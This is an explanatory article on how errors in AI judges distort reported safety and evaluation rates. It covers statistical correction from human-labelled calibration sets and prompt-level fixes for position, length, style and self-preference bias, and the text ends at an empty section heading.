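# Correcting AI judge scores statistically or debiasing the judge itself

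## How an AI judge's errors distort a reported score

An AI judge is an AI model, or a smaller trained classifier, that grades the output of another AI model. It is also called an autograder or LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). For example, to measure how often a chatbot helps with harmful requests, a tester collects a few thousand of its responses, has the judge mark each one as harmful or harmless, and reports the share marked harmful. This has become a standard way of evaluating AI models. But judges make errors, and averaging over many responses does not remove them. Evaluators can improve the judge, or they can keep it and correct the reported share afterwards. Which approach measures safety more accurately depends on how errors in single verdicts add up to an error in that share.

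### What judges do and why they replaced human graders

Judging takes two main forms. In single-answer (or pointwise) grading, the judge sees a request and one response, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The reported number is then a win rate, the share of comparisons that a given model wins. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single grades can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The two forms can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, and still not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Safety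 tests mostly measure how often something happens, so single-answer grading is the natural choice for them.

AI judges replaced human graders mainly because people are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge they tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Safety researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, had the same problem, since one study may produce thousands of responses that an expert would have to read. Mu (2026) reports in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies often just checked whether a response opened with a stock refusal phrase. That check takes almost no effort, but a response can avoid the phrase and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Researchers then turned to trained classifiers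 and to general-purpose language models with grading instructions.

Large developers also rely on judges. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model has included Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests in which a judge model scores transcripts for misaligned behaviour. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and automatically labelled the answers to forecast how often the model would break content rules.

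### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is used for two different faults in writing about AI judges. A verdict is biased if it depends on something that should not matter, such as the order or length of the answers. Statisticians call an average biased if it would miss the true rate even with unlimited responses. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose that two models are equally good and that a judge always prefers whichever answer it sees first. The judge's verdicts are worthless, but if the tester assigns the order at random, each model wins about half the time, which is correct. The same procedure would also report a tie if one model were better, so random order removes only the error that order itself causes. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions,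 which is compatible with chance. But it also found that order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 when each question was considered individually. Some of those effects ran in opposite directions, so the total hid them.

Evaluators can also deliberately cancel the order effect by averaging results from both orders. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compares videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human-edited videos won 55.6% of the time when the judge saw them first and 20.2% when it saw them second, and the benchmark reports the mean, 37.9%. Averaging removes the order effect from that figure, but it could still be far from how often human viewers would prefer the human-edited videos, and the judge's agreement with human viewers was weak.

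The converse case matters more for safety measurement. A judge might miss one harmful response in ten and flag one harmless response in twenty, at random, without being swayed by length, style or order. Its average will still be wrong at almost every true rate of harmful responses, because the misses and false alarms rarely cancel out exactly. Removing a bias from the verdicts therefore need not make them more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that favour certain positions in a list of rubric options. Rotating the options spread the scores evenly across positions, but it improved agreement with humans only where the judge's position bias had been strong.

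### Measuring a judge's errors

Call the outcome under count "positive"; in a safety test that is a harmful response. The true rate is the share of outputs that careful human labelling of every output would mark positive. The raw score is the share that the judge marks positive, with no correction. Four quantities describe the judge:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive outputs that the judge marks positive.
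- Specificity is the share of truly negative outputs that the judge marks negative. One minus specificity is the false-alarm rate.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. A useless judge has a J of 0 and a perfect one has a J of 1.
- Precision is the share of outputs marked positive that really are positive.

If a safety test has 2,000 responses and 100 of them are harmful, the true rate is 5%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 (J = 0.85) catches 90 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. It flags 185 responses in total, so the tester reports a raw score of 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate.

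This judge classifies 1,895 of the 2,000 responses correctly, or just under 95%. But its precision is only 49%, because just 90 of the 185 responses it flags are harmful. Precision depends on the mix of responses as well as on the judge. If half of the 2,000 responses had been harmful, a judge with the same error rates would have had a precision of 95%. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends against choosing judges by precision or plain accuracy. It prefers J, which does not change with the true rate as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

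Published AI judges can have high accuracy but much lower precision. Mu ran six jailbreak evaluators on the same human-labelled responses. In one dataset, where 73 of 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, the JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision. Those percentages imply that it caught 55 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms. The attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that count as successful, would be 25.8% based on this judge's verdicts, compared with 22.1% based on the human labels.

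### The raw-score formula

The arithmetic of the example works for any judge. Positive verdicts come from two places: truly positive outputs that the judge catches, and truly negative outputs that it flags by mistake. Adding them up gives

expected raw score = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.0925. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for the accuracy of a model's answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive it for attack success rates. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it also holds for win rates, with "humans prefer model A" as the positive outcome.

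Whether the raw score comes out too high or too low depends on which errors are more numerous. False alarms push it up, and there are (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity) of them per response. Misses push it down, at true rate × (1 − sensitivity). When harm is rare, the judge has many harmless responses on which to raise false alarms and few harmful ones to miss, so the score is inflated. When harm is common, misses dominate and the score is deflated. The two cancel where

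true rate = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the judge in the example, this crossing point is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third.

| True rate | Expected raw score | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 1% | 5.85% | +4.85 |
| 5% | 9.25% | +4.25 |
| 20% | 22.0% | +2.0 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 |

The crossing point, the true rate at which a judge's raw score is correct, varies a good deal between judges. Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, whose raw score is too high at every true rate below 75%. A judge that hardly ever raises false alarms has a crossing point near zero, so its raw score is too low at almost every true rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) seems to have used such a judge. Two of its authors labelled 100 responses the judge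 had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. They disagreed with the judge on 14, and 13 of those were harmful responses it had passed as safe. The paper calls its harm rates mild underestimates, but the error may be larger than that. If 13% of everything the judge passed was harmful, a raw score of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%.

### What follows for low rates and for comparisons

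False alarms matter especially in safety tests, which often measure rare events. In the top row of the table, no responses are harmful, yet the judge's score would still be 5%. If a judge is better than chance, its expected raw score cannot fall below its false-alarm rate, however safe the model is. OpenAI's forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. A judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless turn in 10,000 would by itself produce 10 per 100,000. OpenAI accordingly describes the figure as the number of turns that "would be graded as violating" its policy, and warns that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours.

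The same floor lets a reader put an upper limit on a judge's false-alarm rate from the raw score alone. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models with and without jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe-response rates of 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. It also reports that the judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. On the responses without jailbreaks, the false-alarm rate is very unlikely to have been above 11.08%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because with the error rates of the running example, a raw score of 11.08% would correspond to a true rate of about 7%.

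Judge errors also shrink the differences between raw scores. Collot and colleagues show that if the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the expected difference between their raw scores is the true difference multiplied by J. If a developer retrains the model in the running example and cuts its true rate from 5% to 2%, the raw score falls from 9.25% to 6.7%. That drop of 2.55 percentage points is close to the true drop of 3, but a 60% reduction in harm looks like a 28% reduction because both raw scores include false alarms.

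A judge with a higher J does not always produce a raw score closer to the truth. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) were real violations. The judge with a J of 0.61 flagged 196 responses, and the judge with a J of 0.49 flagged 116. The second judge was worse at telling violations from non-violations, but its raw score was closer to the truth because it flagged fewer of both.

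If the judge's error rates differ between models, even the ranking of the models can be a result of those errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so their expected scores are 46% and 60% even though they are equally vulnerable.

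### Why more responses do not help

A tester who reports the 9.25% would usually attach a confidence interval. The standard calculation for 2,000 responses gives a 95% interval of about 8.0% to 10.5%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. With 20,000 responses, the interval would narrow to roughly 8.9% to 9.6%. The calculation accounts only for random variation in which responses the tester collected. It treats each verdict as correct, so a larger sample makes the tester more confident in the wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish validity, which is whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure, from reliability, which concerns variation from sample to sample. Judge error is a problem of validity. Fiedler describes reporting raw scores with neither a correction nor an interval as common practice.

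### Two routes to a better number

One option is a judge-side fix, which changes the judge's prompt, inputs, procedure or model to make each verdict more accurate. An evaluator might rewrite the grading instructions, show a pair of answers in both orders, break a broad question about harm into narrower ones, or switch to a stronger model. In the formula, these changes are meant to bring sensitivity and specificity closer to 1, because the raw score equals the true rate when both are 1. They are also meant to keep irrelevant features from affecting either number.

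The other route is statistical correction, which adjusts the total without changing individual verdicts. People label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded, and the evaluator uses this calibration set to work out how often the judge errs and in which direction. The Rogan-Gladen estimator then solves the raw-score formula for the true rate, while prediction-powered inference shifts the judge's average by the error measured on the labelled sample. Some methods combine the verdicts of several judges instead. In the running example, a correction should move the estimate from 9.25% towards 5%, although the 95 harmless responses that the judge flagged would stay flagged. The interval around the corrected estimate should also allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

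## Measuring the judge against human labels

Both approaches begin with people labelling some of the outputs that the judge has graded. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt needs these labels to check whether the new prompt causes fewer errors, and one who corrects the reported number needs them to estimate the judge's error rates. The labelled outputs, called the calibration set, usually number a few hundred at most, and the way the evaluator chose them determines which error rates he or she can estimate.

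### Deciding what counts as positive

The first step is to write down what counts as positive, so that the labellers and the judge apply the same rule. The word "harmful" alone doesn't settle whether to count a response that refuses and then gives half of the instructions, or one that gives confident instructions that would not work. If the labellers treat faulty instructions as harmless while the judge's prompt defines them as harmful, a difference in definition will look like a judge error. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the rule must also set the score at which a response becomes positive. Collot and colleagues advise tuning that threshold on separate labelled data, because a threshold tuned on the calibration set will look better there than on other data. For the same reason, the evaluator should keep any examples used to improve the judge's prompt out of the calibration set.

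### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample of the graded outputs can estimate every quantity of interest, but it will include few examples of rare outcomes. In the running example, 100 of 2,000 responses are harmful, so 200 random labels would include about 10 harmful responses, and the estimate of sensitivity would depend on those 10. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a more extreme example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one of them would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

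A sample balanced by true label contains as many harmful responses as harmless ones. It works well for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but it does not measure the true rate or the judge's precision, because the evaluator set the mix. It is also hard to build, since nobody knows the true labels in advance. If 5% of responses are harmful, an evaluator has to label about 2,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. The evaluator could take harmful examples from elsewhere, but the measured sensitivity would then apply to the test only if those examples are as hard to recognise as the harmful responses in the test.

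The evaluator can also use stratified sampling, which means splitting the outputs by the judge's verdict and labeling a random sample from each group. The verdicts already exist, and the flagged group contains many positives. In the running example, 100 labels from that group would include about 49 harmful responses. However, pooling the two groups without adjustment gives misleading rates. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads its labels evenly over the judge's output levels, so it warns that its statistics describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not its average agreement over the whole benchmark.

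| Sample | What it estimates directly | What needs more information |
|---|---|---|
| Random | True rate, sensitivity, specificity, precision | Nothing, but few positives when harm is rare |
| Balanced by true label | Sensitivity, specificity, J | True rate and precision |
| Stratified by verdict | Precision, and the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful | Sensitivity, specificity and true rate, which need weights |

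### Why labelling only flagged outputs is not enough

Evaluators who can label only a few responses may check only those the judge flagged, as one jailbreak audit did. This measures the judge's precision but not its sensitivity or specificity. In the running example, labelling all 185 flagged responses would turn up 90 harmful ones, a precision of 49%. Sensitivity is 90 divided by the number of all harmful responses, including those that the judge missed and nobody has read. It is 90% if the judge missed 10 and 10% if it missed 810. Specificity is also unknown, because it depends on how many of the 1,815 unflagged responses are harmless. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of true rates consistent with partial labels. Here the range runs from 4.5%, if every unflagged response is harmless, to 95.25%, if every one is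 harmful.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors mostly take biopsies from patients who test positive, so studies that count only biopsied patients overestimate the test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity. The remedy is to also label a random sample of the outputs the judge didn't flag, and to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents.

Suppose the evaluator labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, and finds 49 harmful responses in the first group and 1 in the second. Without weights, sensitivity would be 49/50, or 98%, and specificity 99/150, or 66%. But each flagged label stands for 1.85 responses and each unflagged label for 18.15. The weighted estimates are

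sensitivity = (49 × 1.85) / (49 × 1.85 + 1 × 18.15) = 83%

specificity = (99 × 18.15) / (99 × 18.15 + 51 × 1.85) = 95%

The estimated true rate is 5.4%. The weights depend only on how the evaluator drew the sample, so the evaluator can reuse the labels to test a new prompt or a different judge.

The weights are valid only if the outputs people labelled were chosen at random within each group. An auditor who skims the unflagged responses and labels the suspicious ones breaks this condition. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend verifying a random share of the people who test negative. In their own prostate-cancer data, only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he was selected because separate software had spotted a lesion rather than at random.

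Weighting also makes the sensitivity estimate depend heavily on a few labels. If the 100 unflagged responses in the example had contained no harmful responses, estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and with two it would be 71%. The estimated true rate would change less, from 4.5% to 6.3%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases, and a single missed case would have cut that to 70%. In a heart-disease study with 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the 65% sensitivity estimate by only three points.

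Using two judges can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, had two judges grade 3,000 responses. One author labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed, then weighted the two groups by their frequency. Most judge errors are probably among the disagreements, but the sample of agreements is needed to find errors that both judges made.

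### Letting other models help choose the sample

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of other AI models to pick a more representative sample for people to label. The method first computes how well the judge agrees with several other models over all outputs, which requires no human labels. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only that subset, and the evaluator reports how well the judge agrees with their labels. The method relies on the assumption that a subset where the judge's agreement with other models is typical is also one where its agreement with people is typical.

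The method's average error was 18.7% lower than random selection's across five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. It needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach a given error. In one medical dataset it saved 25 labels, or about $1,040 if each label takes five minutes and labeling costs $500 an hour. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and an evaluator normally draws just one sample.

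A more basic limitation for safety rates is that Unell and colleagues designed the method for correlation and agreement statistics on graded scores, and did not test it on sensitivity or specificity. They also deliberately gave up unbiased estimation to lower the average error. The chosen subset is not a plain random sample, so the weights described above do not apply. If all the models overlook the same kind of harmful response, their scores cannot help select such responses for the sample.

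### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

Labellers should not see the judge's verdict, because they may defer to it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The labeller in *Damage Predicts Recovery* did not see either judge's verdict or which version of the model had written the response. If the evaluator stratifies the sample by verdict, they should also shuffle the groups together so that labellers can't guess the verdict from the batch.

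At least two people should label each output, or a good part of the set, so that the evaluator can see how often they differ. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how chatbots yield to users' false medical claims, two people labelled 480 outputs separately and then reconciled their disagreements. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) instead compares its AI judges with two human raters only on outputs that both rated the same. This keeps an AI model from deciding the reference label, but it also removes the hardest outputs, so the judges probably look better than they would on the full set.

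Some disagreements are plain mistakes, and these can badly distort the measured error rates when positives are rare. Suppose the labellers in the running example find all 100 harmful responses but also mark 2% of the 1,900 harmless ones as harmful, for a total of 138. The judge flags 90 of the truly harmful responses but only about 2 of the 38 mislabelled ones, so its apparent sensitivity falls from 90% to 67%. A correction based on these labels would estimate the harmful rate at 6.9%, the labellers' own rate, instead of the true 5%. More careful labelling, or a second look at every output marked harmful, would remove most of this error.

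Other disagreements are real, because informed people who have read the same rule may still differ on whether a response is harmful. Adding labellers then measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that, for 30% of items, the decision to allow or suppress the item differed depending on whether it was based on one rating or the full distribution of ratings. It also found that making raters choose a single answer to an ambiguous question can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. For such tasks, it recommends comparing the distribution of the judge's ratings with that of the human ratings.

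In these cases no single rate is correct. A correction estimates the rate that the same labelling procedure would have produced on every output. That procedure might be a majority vote of three people from a given pool who apply a given rule. If the evaluator recruits different people, or counts a response as harmful when any one of the three objects, the target rate changes even though the responses do not. A report of a corrected rate should therefore describe who labelled the outputs and how they settled disagreements.

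How much people disagree with each other also gives a fair standard for the judge. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well seven AI validators found faulty pairs in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. It scored both the validators and human panels against other people's labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect grader. Six of the seven validators did worse than a single person, but even a panel of five people reached only 0.365.

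### Computing error rates with intervals

Once the human labels are final, the evaluator counts four groups: positives caught, positives missed, false alarms, and negatives correctly passed. These counts give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and each needs a confidence interval. If a random sample of 200 contains 10 harmful responses and the judge catches 9, a standard 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. If the judge correctly passes 181 of the 190 harmless responses, the interval for specificity is much narrower, about 91% to 97%. The best way to divide a label budget between estimating sensitivity and estimating specificity depends on the correction that will use the estimates.

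These intervals assume that each label is independent evidence, which is often untrue. *Why LLMs Give In* had about 48 outputs for each medical question, and a judge that misunderstands a question may err on all of them. Even a correlation of 0.1 within questions would mean that 480 labels give only as much information as about 84 independent ones. The study therefore used a bootstrap that redrew whole questions, instead of single outputs, many times and recomputed the result each time.

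Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each graded model before attempting any correction. In one of his tests, a judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions. The interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance.

### Why agreement and kappa mislead when positives are rare

Many papers instead report raw agreement, the share of outputs on which judge and humans give the same label. When few outputs are faulty, a judge can score well on this measure by flagging almost nothing. The AI panel in the BLiMP study flagged 1.7% of pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. It therefore found at most 31% of the faulty pairs, yet its agreement with the human labels was at least 92.8%. Similarly, Choi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at checking GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions, but approving every answer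 would have been about 80.5% accurate, because GPT-5.5 had answered that share correctly.

Cohen's kappa is meant to allow for this. It subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall share of positive labels but assigned them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The always-negative judge gets 0, as it should, but kappa has another problem, because it depends on how common positives are. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.85 however common harmful responses are, but its kappa is 0.85 when half of the responses are harmful, 0.61 when 5% are, and 0.25 when 1% are.

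Kappa can therefore be higher for the worse judge. The table uses the two judges that Collot and colleagues compared on 1,000 responses with 83 violations, and adds a judge that never flags anything.

| Judge | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 | 84.7% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 | 89.5% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
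| Never flags | 0 | 83 | 0 | 917 | 91.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge first. Kappa ranks it last but puts B above A, although A has the higher J. Collot and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable here because it measures the consistency of two fallible raters, whereas someone evaluating a judge treats the human labels as the truth. They recommend J or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five models. The figure was 67.5% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model, which favors J.

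The sampling design still matters when using J. In the earlier sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, the unweighted J would be 0.64, well below the real 0.85. Kappa also changes with the sample. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, obtained a kappa of 0.63 in one labelling session and 0.28 in another that deliberately included more items the AI had graded critical. The study does not compare the two figures and reports the results for each grade separately.

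### Separating the sources of bias with a regression

Error rates show how often a judge is wrong, but not whether it is generally harsh, favours one model or rewards length. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate these effects together in a Bayesian regression. For scores from 1 to 10, the model with all the terms combined is

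score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model) + β(grader, model) + β(length, grader) × length

Here φ is a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly, and the cutpoints c divide that scale into the ten scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, an ordinary logistic regression takes the place of the first line. The data must include scores from people as well as from the judge. Each coefficient then isolates one effect:

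- β(grader) is how generous or harsh a grader is overall. If the judge's value is below the human one, the judge gives lower scores to the same responses.
- β(model) is how well a graded model does after allowing for differences between graders. This is usually what the evaluation set out to measure.
- β(grader, model) is any extra credit that a particular grader gives a particular model. A positive value for a judge grading its own model family suggests self-preference.
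- β(length, grader) is how much a grader's scores rise with length. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on pairwise comparisons, using the difference in length between two answers, and note that it works for single scores too.

Because the regression is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. It can also explain low agreement. In one example, most of the disagreement came from constant differences in how harshly the graders scored. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, was below zero, but it rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's overall harshness. An evaluator can adjust for constant differences like these, but not for random inconsistency.

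All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show that the regression can detect such effects, but not how large the effects are in real judges. The grader coefficient also can't replace sensitivity and specificity. At a true rate of one third, the misses and false alarms of the judge in the running example cancel out, so the grader coefficient would show no bias even though the judge would still be wrong about one response in fifteen.

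## Reducing position, length, style and self-preference bias in the judge

Most published methods for preventing a judge's errors target a specific bias. Judges may favour the answer presented first, the longer one, the one with headings and bullet points, or the one they generated. Researchers have studied these biases mainly in pairwise comparison, so not every method works for safety tests, where the judge usually grades one response at a time.

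### Testing for one bias at a time

The standard test is a probe pair: two answers that differ in only one respect, so that the evaluator knows in advance what an unbiased judge would decide. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave four kinds of probe pair to five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The two answers in each pair are meant to be equally good, so the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is

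bias score = share of verdicts for the suspect answer − share of verdicts for the other answer

where the suspect answer is the first, the longer, the formatted or the judge's own. A score of 0 means no net preference, and 1 means that the judge always picks the suspect answer.

| Bias | Probe pair | Bias scores with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The same answer twice | At most 0.04 |
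| Length | An answer and a padded version of it | −0.12 (Claude) to +0.44 (Llama) |
| Style | The same content in markdown and in plain prose | +0.10 (GPT-4o) to +0.76 (Gemini Pro) |
| Self-preference | Answers by the judge's family and another family, written to the same depth | Varied, and not always towards the judge's own family |

The reassuring position scores come from a weak test, because the answers compared were identical. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers. They then had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two similar but not identical answers, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65.0% of cases, and an early Claude model in 23.8%. The position scores also understate how much the judges that Soumik tested depended on order. When verdicts that changed with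 the order counted as ties, Llama's ties on 400 real comparisons rose from 14 to 67, so order decided roughly 13% of the comparisons. A better test counts how many verdicts change when real answers of similar quality are shown in the opposite order.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%. Soumik used a language model to expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, and Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer the expanded answers. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would pass this test, so he also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs, which shows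 that they did penalize missing content.

Evaluators should show each style pair in both orders, as Soumik's test did, so that they don't mistake a preference for the first answer for a preference for markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. A preference for markdown is only an error if readers don't share it. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while Gemini Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only about half the pairs, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too wide for those limitations to explain. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude's style score was 1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing, so evaluators should build probes from the kind of output they intend to grade.

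### Swapping the order

The usual fix for position bias takes two calls to the judge:

1. Show the pair in one order and record the verdict.
2. Show it in the other order and translate the verdict back to the original labels.
3. If both verdicts name the same winner, keep it. Otherwise record a tie.

Zheng and colleagues called this the conservative approach. As an alternative, they proposed assigning the order at random, which takes less compute but needs a large sample for the position bias to even out.

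Soumik tested the two-call version on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which had 400 pairs of chatbot answers labeled with human preferences, swapping raised agreement with those labels for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, which had 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, swapping lowered agreement for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points according to the results table (the paper's text gives a wider range). The loss was statistically significant for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama.

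The rule for ties explains much of this difference. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons a tie, whereas every LLMBar pair has a winner. Suppose swapping the order of the answers reverses a judge's verdict on 20% of pairs that have a winner. One of the two verdicts on each of these pairs is right, so a single call in random order would get half of them right. Recording them all as ties gets none right, which lowers accuracy by 10 points even though the judge hasn't changed. An evaluator who only needs a win rate can avoid this problem by counting each tie as half a win for each side, which gives the same result as averaging the two orders.

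Consistency is also a poor goal in itself. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to its prompt, but warned that this might not make it more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but still biased. Swapping the order of answers is also impossible when a judge grades single responses.

### Reasoning, rubrics and a combined prompt

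A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, each shown with its answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, although it often copied the mistake from an answer it was grading. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and then saw its own solution as a reference. Reference answers work for questions that have one right answer, but the question of whether a response is harmful rarely does.

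Soumik compared nine set-ups, including the plain prompt, and the main results cover five of them. With the rubric prompt, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gives a separate verdict. With the reasoning prompt, it first writes a step-by-step analysis. The combined set-up merges these two into one prompt and runs it in both orders. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench, then on LLMBar.

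| Judge | Plain | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
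| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose the most, from 58.0% to 69.5% with the combined set-up. Gemini Flash reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, roughly a fifteenth of Claude's cost. But each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so Flash's lead over Claude and Llama, both at 69.5%, could be due to chance.

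With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, one or two might look significant by chance. The paper reports in some places that two improvements remain significant after correcting for this, and in others three, because the count depends on which test in its appendix is used. A regression that adjusts for the difficulty of each comparison leaves three: the combined set-up for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning for Claude. A simpler paired test leaves only the two combined results, because Claude's reasoning result has a p-value of 0.004, just above the corrected threshold of about 0.003. No set-up significantly improved Gemini Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench, though 400 comparisons could not reliably detect a gain of less than 4 or 5 points.

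Adding only a rubric had little effect on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's agreement by 8 points on LLMBar. The combined set-up raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 13 on the other. Telling the judge to reason was the only change that never lowered agreement for any judge on either benchmark. It also needs only one call, so it is the safest default of those tested. However, Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, and the instruction may help less with newer judges that already reason without it.

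### Warning the judge and asking it to review itself

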